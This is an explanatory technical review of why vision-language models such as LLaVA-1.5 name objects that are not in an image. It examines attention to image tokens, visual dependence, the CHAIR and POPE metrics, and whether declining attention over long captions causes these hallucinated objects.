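# Declining attention to the image during long generations and its link to hallucinated objects in vision-language models

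## How vision-language models describe images and how hallucinated objects are counted

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and replies in text. When asked to describe a photograph, it usually writes a fluent paragraph, which may mention objects that are not in the photograph. Researchers call these hallucinated objects, while objects that are in the photograph are grounded.

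*IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The picture shows vehicles outdoors, with no people or handbags. LLaVA-1.5 described it in about ninety words, and late in the description it mentioned people, a person and a handbag, with four false mentions in total. These additions are plausible because people and handbags often appear near parked cars, so a reader without the picture could not tell that they were false.

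Over a long description, the share of the model's attention that goes to the image usually falls, and hallucinated objects tend to appear towards the end. To judge whether the first trend causes the second, we need to know fairly exactly what "attention to the image" means and how researchers count hallucinated objects.

### From picture to text

LLaVA-1.5 is the model to learn first because much of the research uses it in experiments. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from a vision encoder, a projector and a language model that serves as the decoder (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

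The vision encoder is CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. It takes a 336-by-336-pixel image and divides it into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 pixels a side. It then turns each square into one vector, which gives 576 vectors. The projector changes the length of each vector to match the language model's word vectors, from 1,024 numbers to 5,120 in the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. The number of vectors stays the same. In the original LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix multiplication. Liu and colleagues later replaced it with a small two-layer network.

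The 576 converted vectors are the image tokens. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that they go before the user's instruction. The decoder therefore receives a single sequence containing a short fixed preamble, the 576 image tokens, the instruction, and the description it has generated so far. It processes the image tokens as if they were unusual words near the start of the text.

Other models use different numbers of image tokens. Yang and colleagues list 32 for InstructBLIP, 256 per image tile for InternVL3, and up to 2,880 for LLaVA-NeXT. The same percentage of attention may not mean the same thing for 32 tokens as for 2,880, which is one reason to be careful when comparing models.

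Another reason is the age of LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023 but is still a standard test model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) tests its new design on it, and Yang and colleagues test it alongside newer models such as Qwen3-VL. A result from LLaVA-1.5 alone is evidence about only one early design, which processes images at a fixed and fairly low resolution.

That coarse view suggests an explanation of hallucination that does not involve declining attention. Liu and colleagues note that the detailed descriptions in LLaVA's training data may themselves contain some hallucinated content. Yet hallucination dropped significantly when they raised the input resolution to 448 by 448 pixels. They interpret this to mean that a model that cannot make out the details mentioned in its training descriptions learns to supply such details anyway. If so, part of the problem arises during training,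 before the model generates any caption.

### Attention and the image attention share

The decoder is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5. In each layer, tokens draw information from the tokens before them through attention. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. The query q of the newest token meets the key k of every token so far, its own included. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the number of entries d, gives a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

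$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}, \qquad z_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The layer then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the result on. The weights are all positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose the row holds five tokens: two image tokens, the instruction "Describe", and the first two words of a caption, "A car". The query comes from "car", and the scores are invented.

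| Token | Score z | e^z | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
| Image token 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |
| "Describe" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| "A" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| "car" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.18 |

The exponentials sum to 14.83, and the two image tokens contribute 10.11 of that, so the image attention share is 10.11 / 14.83, or 0.68. In general, if A is the sum of the exponentials over the image tokens and T is the sum over the text tokens, the share is A / (A + T).

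A real layer does this many times in parallel. Each parallel copy is a head, with its own queries, keys and values, so a single token has as many image attention shares as there are heads in all the layers together. Yang and colleagues take the plain average over every layer and head:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L H} \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_{t,j}$$

Here t is the token's position in the response, L is the number of layers, and H is the number of heads per layer. In the vehicle scene, this share fell to 6.2% in the second half of LLaVA-1.5's description.

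The average is convenient, but it hides differences between heads. Two heads with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as two heads at 0.5, although one head in the first pair attends almost entirely to the image. Averaging over only some layers or heads will also give different figures for the same model. The share also ignores the values that the attention weights multiply, so it can be large even when the image tokens carry little information and contribute little to the next word.

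The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new word. The image tokens come before the caption, and tokens in the decoder attend only backwards, so nothing the model writes later can change the image's stored keys and values. The cache therefore holds the same image information at word 300 as at word 3, although the share of attention that newer queries give it can vary.

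### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the decoder produces one number, a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the row, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. Once the hallucinated word "handbag" is in the caption, the model uses it as input at every later step, just as it uses the correct words.

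There are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example. Asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5 assigned 91.2% to "No", which was correct, and 8.8% to "Yes". The model will therefore always answer this question correctly under greedy decoding but get it wrong about once in eleven tries under sampling, even though it computes the same probabilities from the picture each time.

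Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey the common refinements in *Beyond Tokens*. A temperature setting makes the distribution sharper or flatter before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Beam search, which involves no chance, extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. A comparison between models with and without a remedy needs the same picking rule for both, because otherwise the rule may account for the difference. Liu and colleagues evaluated LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding so that others could reproduce their numbers.

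The probabilities depend on both the picture and the text so far. The model's language prior is what it would predict from the text alone, and it reflects which objects usually occur together. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) separated the two influences in earlier captioning systems by training one model on images alone and another on preceding words alone. For a picture without a fork, one captioning system had written "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the words-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

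### Counting hallucinated objects

The same paper introduced CHAIR, still the usual way to count hallucinated objects in captions. CHAIR relies on MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked objects of 80 kinds. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. It takes care that a hot dog does not count as a dog. It then checks each match against the objects in the picture. There are two scores:

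$$\text{CHAIR-i} = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-s} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Rohrbach and colleagues counted an object as present if annotators had marked it in the picture or people had named it in their own captions. The annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out much of what they see. When the program used only one of these sources, it counted some objects that were really there as hallucinated.

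Because neither score penalises a caption for leaving objects out, careful researchers also report object recall, the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it to check that reducing hallucinations has not made captions omit real content.

To see how the scores work, suppose the annotations for a street scene list a car, a truck, a bicycle and a traffic light, and the model writes: "A red car is parked beside a truck. A bicycle leans against a wall. A woman with a handbag walks past the car." The program finds six object mentions: car, truck, bicycle, person (from "woman"), handbag, and car again. It ignores the wall, which is not among the 80 kinds. The person and the handbag are not in the picture, so CHAIR-i is 2/6, or 33%. CHAIR-s counts any caption with at least one hallucinated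 object as a failure, so it would be 100% if this were the only caption. Three of the four annotated objects appear in the caption, so recall is 75%. If the model had stopped after "A red car is parked", both CHAIR scores would be zero and recall would be 25%.

In current practice, the model writes a whole paragraph. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses a typical protocol, in which the model is asked to describe the image in detail and can generate at most 512 tokens. Under a similar protocol, Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on 500 MSCOCO images and measured a CHAIR-s of 51.4%, a CHAIR-i of 15.9% and a recall of 77.8%. About one in six object mentions was false, which was enough to put at least one false object in about half of the captions.

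LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 84 words, while the 2018 systems tested by Rohrbach and colleagues wrote single sentences, so the gap between its 51.4% and their 7.4% to 17.7% does not show that captioning has got worse. The wording of the request also affects the score. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description", and CHAIR-s rose from 32.7% to 62.7% as the captions lengthened.

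Partly for that reason, Li and colleagues proposed POPE, which replaces captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" half of the time. For the questions about absent objects, the random version picks any absent object, the popular version picks those most frequent in the dataset, and the adversarial version picks those that most often appear with the objects in the image. Li and colleagues based the two harder versions, popular and adversarial, on what they had seen in captions. In four of the models they tested, between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects in an average image were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO.

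The usual summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) and recall (the share of objects present that got a "yes"), which is different from object recall in captions. With greedy decoding, Yang and colleagues measured an F1 of 87.0 for LLaVA-1.5 on the random version and 84.0 on the adversarial one. F1 scores should be reported with the proportion of "yes" answers, since Yin and colleagues attribute some reported gains simply to models answering "yes" more often.

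A more basic limit of POPE is that it doesn't test long descriptions. The model answers in one word, directly after the image and a short question, so there is no long response over which its attention to the image could decline. A remedy that improves POPE scores may be useful, but the improvement provides very little evidence about what happens at the two-hundredth word of a caption.

AMBER contains both kinds of test. Yang and colleagues describe it as having 1,004 images with exhaustive annotations of objects, their attributes and their relations. One part consists of 14,216 yes/no questions. In the other, the model describes each image freely, and the main score is the percentage of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. Another score covers hallucinations that match what people would also expect to see.

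AMBER's main score for free descriptions and CHAIR-s can rank models in opposite orders, even though they appear to measure the same thing. Yang and colleagues report hallucination rates of 51.4% on CHAIR-s and 32.4% on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5, compared with 30.4% and 72.2% for the newer InternVL3. The two benchmarks use different images, annotations and prompts, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. The prompt is probably a significant factor. When they shortened the CHAIR request to "Describe this image.", InternVL3's average description grew from 105 to 405 words, and its CHAIR-s rose to 51.0%. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to interpret without the benchmark, prompt and caption length.

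### Three questions to keep apart

With these measures, we can separate the claims that make up the fading-attention explanation. One is that the image attention share falls as a response goes on. We can measure whether this happens, and in which models, without counting hallucinated objects.

Attention to the image could decline and errors could accumulate over the same stretch of text without either causing the other. For instance, a model might name the large, obvious objects first and leave the small, uncertain ones for the end. It would then make more mistakes late in the caption even if its attention to the image stayed constant.

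Reversing the decline in attention to the image may not show whether that decline causes hallucinated objects. A method that raises attention may lower CHAIR only because the model names fewer objects. It may also fail because it disturbs something else in the decoder, in which case low attention could still be a cause.

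## Measurements of reliance on the image over the course of a response

Researchers have measured a model's reliance on the image in two ways. One is to add up the attention weights on the image tokens at each step. The other is to remove the image, keep the text, and measure how much the next-token prediction changes. The size of this change is called the model's visual dependence. Both quantities fall over the course of a response, but both can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the model relying less on the image.

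### Attention weights

Yang and colleagues made the broadest attention measurement. They had eight open models describe the same 500 MSCOCO photographs, with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. The models were LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and InstructBLIP, each with seven or eight billion parameters. For every generated token, they computed the image attention share, averaged over all layers and heads. Because captions differ in length, they divided each one into 20 consecutive bins, each holding 5% of its tokens.

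The share fell from the first bin to the last in all eight models. The drop ranged from 53% (InternVL3) to 80% (LLaVA-OneVision) in seven of them, but was only 26% in InstructBLIP, which compresses the whole image into 32 tokens.

These falls are relative, so a share that drops from 40% to 20% and one that drops from 4% to 2% have both fallen by half. Yang and colleagues also scaled each curve to its own first bin, so all the curves start at the same height and do not show which model gives the image more attention.

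The bins also cover very different amounts of text. Qwen3-VL's captions averaged 324 words and LLaVA-1.5's averaged 84, so the last bin comes after roughly 300 words for Qwen3-VL and 80 for LLaVA-1.5. Caption length may explain some of the difference between models. InstructBLIP averaged 92 words, InternVL3 105 and LLaVA-OneVision 214, and their falls increase in the same order. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and InstructBLIP's small number of image tokens could also explain its shallow curve.

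Across the eight models, the mean share fell from 17.9% early in the caption to 13.8% in the second half. This is a relative fall of 23%, far smaller than the 53% to 80% between the first and last bins. Most likely, the share starts high, drops within the first few words, and then declines slowly, which would explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' plots of individual tokens fit this reading, since early tokens spread over a range of higher shares before the rest settle into a narrow low band. If so, the decline between, say, the fortieth and eightieth words is much more gradual than a comparison of the first and last bins suggests. This matters because the fading-attention explanation is mainly about what happens late in a caption.

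An average over heads could also fall because a few heads changed a lot. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared the first 20% of tokens with the last 20% for each head in every layer of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. The share was lower at the end in 91.1% to 99.5% of heads, depending on the model, so the fall is widespread in all three. This count includes only the direction of change, so a head that drops from 0.30 to 0.29 counts the same as one that drops from 0.30 to 0.05.

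Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, also found a decline in LLaVA-1.5. They used 300 random MSCOCO images and the same average over layers and heads, but measured the share at single tokens, spaced evenly from the start of the response to its end, instead of averaging over bins. The curve for one caption would be jagged, because a single token may be a noun or a comma, but averaging over 300 images smooths it. Yang and colleagues had also measured LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO photographs, so this result strengthens the evidence for that model but does not extend it to others.

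Zhang and colleagues also measured where attention lands within the image, separately from how much the image receives. They rescaled the weights so that the image tokens alone summed to one, then added up the weights inside the outline of an annotated object. Suppose an object fills a tenth of the picture. If one head puts 10% of its attention on the image and nine tenths of that on the object, the object receives 9% of the head's total attention. If another head puts 40% on the image but spreads it evenly, the object receives only 4%. The image's total share of attention can therefore fall during a caption while a larger fraction of that share lands on the relevant objects. Zhang and colleagues used the rescaled measure to compare the model with and without their remedy, but did not track it through the caption.

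### The mix of words in a caption

Both studies average over all tokens, and most tokens in a caption do not name objects. Predicting words like "the" and "of" requires little information from the picture. When Yang and colleagues selected the 40% of text positions with the lowest image attention, function words and punctuation made up 55.6% of the selection, not much more than their share of ordinary English prose, which is roughly half. A more informative figure is the mean share of attention on the image at tokens where a model correctly named an object. It was 20.0%, which is higher than the average over all tokens even early in the caption.

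If the model attends to the image more when generating object words than other words, a change in the mix of words could by itself lower the average attention to the image. Suppose the image always receives 30% of the attention for object words and 10% for all other words. If object words make up a quarter of the early text and a tenth of the late text, the average falls from 15% to 12%, although the share for each kind of word stays the same.

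Long captions do drift in this direction. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a model's caption that describes a snowy valley with a lake and ends by praising the scene as an ideal place for hiking, skiing or admiring the winter. Such a sentence follows easily from the text before it and names hardly anything new.

The mix of words cannot explain the start of the curve, though. The share is highest there, yet captions usually open with a formula such as "The image shows", which names no object. This formula takes up most of the first bin, which contains only about four words in an 84-word caption. The steep early drop therefore looks like a real effect of position. The slower decline afterwards could partly reflect what the model is writing about, and we would need to compare words of the same kind at different positions to know how much.

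### Predictions with and without the image

Attention weights show where a token draws information from, but not whether that information changed the outcome. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, tested the image's effect more directly. At each step they ran the model on the same instruction and the same caption so far, once with the image and once without it, and measured how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities were. Later researchers have adopted this approach.

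Several distances would serve. Favero and colleagues mainly used the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities of token i with and without the image, respectively. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

Two cases with invented probabilities show how it behaves. In each, the model is describing a kitchen and only two words are possible.

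| | "toaster" | "fridge" | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, with the image | 0.64 | 0.36 | |
| Case A, without the image | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Case B, with the image | 0.99 | 0.01 | |
| Case B, without the image | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

In case A, greedy decoding picks "toaster" with the image and "fridge" without it, so the image changes the word. In case B, the model writes "toaster" either way, and the image only makes it more confident. The distance between the predictions with and without the image is nevertheless similar in both cases, so we cannot infer from a given level of visual dependence how often the image changes what the model writes.

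Favero and colleagues applied the measure to captions that LLaVA wrote for images from the MSCOCO validation set. The average distance shrank as the captions grew, which they called conditioning dilution, or a fading memory effect. They also found that the number of hallucinated objects by position rose over the same stretch of text. Unlike CHAIR, their measure needs no annotations, so it can be computed for any image and any token.

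Those results are two years old and concern one early model. Anand and colleagues later measured the same distance, which they called visual dependency, and found that it also fell steeply as the number of generated tokens increased.

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, give values position by position. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on LLaVA-Bench, a small and varied set of 60 questions about 24 images that include paintings, sketches and memes. As their distance they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p_i log(p_i / q_i) over all tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit, so its values are not comparable with Hellinger distances. The means for the first thirteen tokens of the answers were:

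| Position in the answer | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| First token | 1.36 |
| Second token | 0.53 |
| Third token | 0.97 |
| Fourth to eighth tokens | between 0.50 and 0.76 |
| Ninth to thirteenth tokens | between 0.36 and 0.47 |

The divergence falls from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, but not steadily. It more than halves between the first token and the second, then nearly doubles at the third. Ren and colleagues suggest that the fall is uneven because many of the tokens do not name objects, a problem that also affects the attention averages.

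At the first token, the run without the image has only a question about a missing picture as input, and it may favour a quite different opening. After a word or two, both runs are continuing the same sentence. Excluding the first token, the mean falls from 0.66 over the next six tokens to about 0.47 over the last six, a much smaller decline than the one from 1.36 to 0.42.

Thirteen tokens are also only about ten words. Ren and colleagues consider their result broadly in line with that of Favero and colleagues, and it is for the opening of an answer. But it does not cover the hundredth word of a description, where the fading-attention explanation needs evidence.

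### Why visual dependence can fall harmlessly

Visual dependence compares a run with the image to a run without it. Both runs use the same earlier text, which the model wrote while it had the image. The run without the image therefore still includes a description of it, and that description gets fuller with every sentence.

In one caption examined by Favero and colleagues, the word "kitchen" was likely even without the image because the preceding words already implied the scene. In another of their examples, a model that has written "Peanut bu" can finish the phrase without the image. They also observed that the runs with and without the image agreed closely on articles and punctuation and differed most on objects and attributes. They therefore cautioned that low dependence on the image at a token does not mean the token is hallucinated, and that a fall in dependence is not necessarily a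 problem if the text already contains everything relevant.

How much low visual dependence matters late in a caption depends on what the model writes next. If the model elaborates on a stove and a sink it has already mentioned, low visual dependence is harmless. If it goes on to mention a kettle, the earlier words can make a kettle on the counter likely but cannot establish that there is one. An average over all late tokens combines these two cases. It would be more informative to measure visual dependence at the words that introduce a new object, both early and late in the caption.

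In a second comparison, Anand and colleagues removed both the image and the words of the instruction and caption that received the most attention in an early layer from the reference run. The distance between this run and the normal one did not shrink as the text grew. They conclude that the model depends mainly on its text late in a response.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison cannot show that the text is substituting for the picture. Deleting the key words from a passage would disrupt the prediction of its next word even if no picture had been involved. Under their rule, the number of words that the reference run keeps also levels off while the caption grows, so the run loses an increasing fraction of a long caption. That loss alone could keep the distance high.

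Information from the image can also reach a late word indirectly, and the two measures treat this differently. When the model processes an early caption word, that word attends to the image, so its stored keys and values may carry visual information that the word alone does not express. A later token can pick up this information by attending to the earlier word. The image attention share counts this as attention to text. Visual dependence includes the indirect effect of the image, because the run without the image recomputes the caption's keys and values from the words alone.

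A falling attention share may therefore overstate how much visual information the model has lost. But visual dependence also falls, which suggests that the indirect route does not fully make up for the decline in direct attention. This argument would be stronger if both measures came from the same captions and from words of the same kind.

### Low divergence as a stand-in for hallucination

Ren and colleagues present their values by token position as indications of how likely hallucination is, but they inferred that likelihood from the divergence itself and did not count hallucinated objects at those positions. The values therefore cannot be evidence that low reliance on the image and hallucinated objects occur together.

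The reasoning behind this step is in their appendix. They define hallucination as a response y that is nearly independent of the image v, given the prompt x. They measure dependence by conditional mutual information, which equals an average divergence over images:

$$I(y; v \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{v \mid x}\left[ D_{KL}\big(P(y \mid v, x) \,\|\, P(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

From this they conclude that a lower divergence means stronger hallucination. This is nearly true by definition, and their definition of hallucination is not the usual one. Whether a response names objects absent from the picture is not necessarily tied to whether it depends on the image. Suppose a model mistakes a coat on a chair for a person. The image has strongly changed the prediction, so the divergence is high, but the person is still hallucinated. Conversely, a model that writes "table" after "a plate of food on a"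 may be right even if it would have written the same word without the image.

There is also a technical gap between the equation, where P(y | x) is the average of the model's predictions over all the images that might accompany the prompt, and the calculation by Ren and colleagues, who use the model's prediction when it receives no image. A model asked to describe a picture it hasn't received is in an unusual situation, and its output may not resemble an average over real pictures.

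One comparison used an independent standard of correctness. LLaVA-1.5's answers to POPE's random questions were split into those with and without hallucinations. The mean divergence between the model's predictions and its language prior was 0.46 for answers with hallucinations and 1.20 for those without. In this test, at least, the predictions were closer to the language prior, on average, when the model got the answer wrong.

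But most of these errors were probably objects that the model overlooked, not objects it hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5 on these questions, Ren and colleagues report a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 72.8%. POPE's random version has 3,000 questions, half of them about objects in the picture, so these figures imply about 408 wrong "no" answers and about 93 wrong "yes" answers. The hallucinated group appears to include both kinds. In a separate test of whether the vision encoder could detect the objects in that group, Ren and colleagues report a recall of 98.3%, which makes sense only if some of the objects were in the picture. If the group contains all the wrong answers, about four fifths of it is overlooked objects. Because the answers are one word long, the comparison also cannot measure a decline over time.

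Anand and colleagues similarly assume that more visually grounded outputs, as measured by visual dependence, contain fewer hallucinations. They also count hallucinated objects separately, using CHAIR, and those counts are better evidence of hallucination.

### Which models the measurements cover

The attention measurements cover fairly recent open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and attention to the image falls in both. However, all eight models are small. Yang and colleagues tested their remedy on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but their attention curves come from the versions with seven or eight billion.

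The evidence on visual dependence is narrower. Favero and colleagues' curve comes from LLaVA and Ren and colleagues' values from LLaVA-1.5, both designs from 2023. Anand and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL. Repeating the measurement on newer open models would be quite easy, since it requires only a second run without the image.

Outsiders cannot read the attention weights of closed models. These models run on the provider's servers, which return text and at most some token probabilities. Visual dependence is easier to measure in principle, because it uses only the model's outputs. A researcher would still need an interface that accepts a fixed partial caption, with and without the picture, and returns the probabilities for the next token. An interface that returns only the few most probable tokens would allow a rough estimate. These measurements on small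 open models therefore cannot establish whether the largest commercial models show the same decline.

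## Whether hallucinated objects coincide with low attention to the image

If fading attention causes hallucinated objects, attention to the image should be lower when a model names an absent object than when it names a present one. Researchers can test this by labelling each object in a caption as hallucinated or grounded and comparing attention to the image at the two kinds of word. Finding no difference would be strong evidence against the explanation, though finding one would not prove that low attention causes the errors.

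### Late, uncertain and familiar objects

Before researchers compared attention, they knew that hallucinated objects come late in captions. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) studied captions written by MiniGPT-4, an early open model. They scored each object's position by dividing its place in the caption by the caption's length. People marked the hallucinated objects by hand in captions for 200 MSCOCO images, and hallucinated objects were most concentrated towards the end.

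The pattern held for another 5,000 MSCOCO examples, for images from two other collections, and for short descriptions by models such as BLIP-2. Fading attention doesn't easily explain the result for short descriptions, because a single sentence is too short for much of a slow decline. Something else probably contributes, such as the order in which models name things, though the steep drop in attention over the first few words could still play a part.

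Zhou and colleagues also scored each object's uncertainty as the negative logarithm of its probability. A word with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one with 0.15 scores 1.90. Hallucinated objects mostly had high scores. In one caption, MiniGPT-4 mentioned a window that was not there. At that step "window" had a probability of 0.15, "book" 0.17 and "child" 0.13, so no word was clearly the most likely.

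Their remaining feature was co-occurrence. For two objects a and b, let S(a) and S(b) be the sets of descriptions that mention each:

$$c(a,b) = \frac{|S(a) \cap S(b)|}{|S(a)| + |S(b)|}$$

If 100 descriptions mention a fork, 300 mention a plate and 80 mention both, the value is 80/(100 + 300), or 0.2. A caption's score is the sum of these values for every pair of a hallucinated object and another object in the caption. Captions with hallucinated objects scored higher, but this is weak evidence that familiar combinations matter, because the formula gives a caption without hallucinated objects a score of zero and each additional one can only raise the score. The 2018 experiment in which a words-only model predicted the absent fork is more direct evidence.

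Zhou and colleagues used these features to build LURE, a separate vision-language model that revises captions. They trained it on captions to which GPT-3.5 had added plausible false objects. A program first replaces uncertain and late objects in a finished caption with placeholders, and LURE then uses the image to fill or delete each one. Across six models, this removed 41% to 69% of the hallucinated objects and only 0.7% to 2.7% of the correct ones.

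Position and uncertainty therefore help find suspect words, but LURE's success does not explain why late words are suspect. Zhou and colleagues suggested that earlier errors and uncertainties accumulate and mislead the model. They did not measure attention.

### Attention at hallucinated and grounded objects

Yang and colleagues compared the position and image attention of hallucinated and grounded mentions in their eight models. Within the same caption, hallucinated mentions came 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later than grounded ones, depending on the model, or about 10 to 44 words later in a 200-word caption. The mean share of attention on the image, over all layers and heads, was 0.1% to 9.7% lower at the hallucinated mentions.

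Comparing grounded and hallucinated mentions within one caption is a good design because the image is the same for both. But the gap in attention is small. If the share of attention on the image were 20% at grounded mentions, a relative difference of 9.7% would lower it to about 18%, and a difference of 0.1% would hardly be measurable. The share fell much further over the course of a caption in the same models.

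Position alone could explain most or all of this gap. Averaged over the eight models, the share of attention on the image fell by 23% between the early part of the caption and the second half. If that fall is steady and spans half the caption's length, a word that comes 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points later in the caption should coincide with about 2% to 10% less attention to the image, whether or not the word is hallucinated. This estimate is rough because it is based on all tokens, not only object words.

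*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025) argues that raw attention weights are a poor measure because every layer mixes information between tokens, so a weight in one layer does not show how much an input token contributed to the output. The paper instead uses relevancy maps, which trace each input token's contribution through the whole network, and measures the image tokens' share of the total relevancy.

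They had InstructBLIP describe the AMBER images and used the benchmark's lists to identify true and hallucinated objects. The fraction of attention on the image was markedly lower for hallucinated objects, a statistically significant difference. Hallucinated objects also had lower probabilities, as in MiniGPT-4's captions.

However, relevancy fell with position and the hallucinated objects came later, so position could again explain some or all of the difference. Fazli and colleagues also pooled objects from different captions. A cluttered picture might lead to a longer caption, with less attention to the image and more errors, without the lower attention causing the errors.

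When they also gave InstructBLIP a plain black canvas, fewer than 10% of the image tokens (at most three of its 32) received over half of the relevancy. High relevancy for the image as a whole therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is using what the picture shows.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, sorted tokens by image attention, mainly in LLaVA-1.5. Hallucination was markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the lowest attention than among the rest. The hallucinated tokens also clustered late in the response. Low-attention tokens tend to come late too, so we would expect the same result if a token's position caused both the low attention and the hallucination.

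Li and colleagues also measured how widely attention spreads across the picture. When LLaVA-1.5 correctly named a computer, attention was concentrated on the computer, but when it hallucinated a potted plant, attention was scattered over the image. They quantified the spread by entropy, where a_i is the attention weight on image token i, averaged over the heads of a layer:

$$D = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

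Hallucinated tokens had significantly higher entropy. The weights in this formula sum to the image's share of attention, not to one, so the entropy depends on both the amount of attention and its spread. If 576 image tokens share the attention equally, the entropy D is 1.59 when the image receives 20% of the attention and 0.87 when it receives 10%. Lower attention to the image at hallucinated tokens would therefore lower their entropy. Because their entropy was higher, either their attention was spread widely enough to outweigh this effect or the image received more attention in the layers that Li and colleagues measured.

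### Similar attention in the later layers

The main evidence against a link between low attention to the image and hallucination comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 MSCOCO images, labelled the objects with CHAIR, and examined the attention layer by layer. For object words, text received most of the attention in layers 3 to 19 and the image received most in layers 20 to 27, before the balance shifted back towards text in the last few layers. For other words, the image received very little attention after the first two layers.

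In layers 20 to 27, where the image dominated, real and hallucinated objects received similar amounts of image attention. In both cases, the attention was concentrated on particular regions of the image. Wang and colleagues conclude that insufficient attention to the image does not cause object hallucination.

The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* repeats the comparison in three more models, using layers 22 to 29 in the larger LLaVA-1.5, 19 to 29 in Shikra and 15 to 28 in Qwen2-VL. There was no statistically significant difference in attention to the image between real and hallucinated objects in any of the four models, but both kinds received significantly more image attention than other words.

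The absence of a significant difference does not show that the amounts of attention are equal. Attention varies a lot from word to word, so a gap of under 10%, like the one Yang and colleagues found, would be easy to miss. The conclusion is also broader than the measurement, which covers eight of the model's 32 layers.

Wang and colleagues' detection test suggests that attention in earlier layers does carry information about hallucination. They compared their detector with SVAR, an existing method that uses the amount of image attention in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5. SVAR flagged 72% of the hallucinated objects, and 65% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. If half of the objects in the test were hallucinated, SVAR flagged about 39% of the real ones, and if fewer than half were, it flagged a smaller share. If attention in those layers were the same for both kinds of object, SVAR would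 have flagged them equally often.

This does not show that attention predicts hallucination independently of position, because a detector that flags low attention will also tend to flag objects mentioned late in the generation, which are more often hallucinated.

### What the attended regions contain

Wang and colleagues propose that the content of the attended regions matters more than the amount of attention. They read that content by applying the logit lens to the image tokens that received the most attention when the model named an object. The logit lens uses the model's output layer to turn a vector from an earlier layer or another position into word scores.

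For a real suitcase, these tokens decoded to word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". For a hallucinated cell phone, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that did not decode to a phone. The region it attended to for a hallucinated handbag decoded to "bottle", and the region for a hallucinated bicycle decoded to "truck" or "motor".

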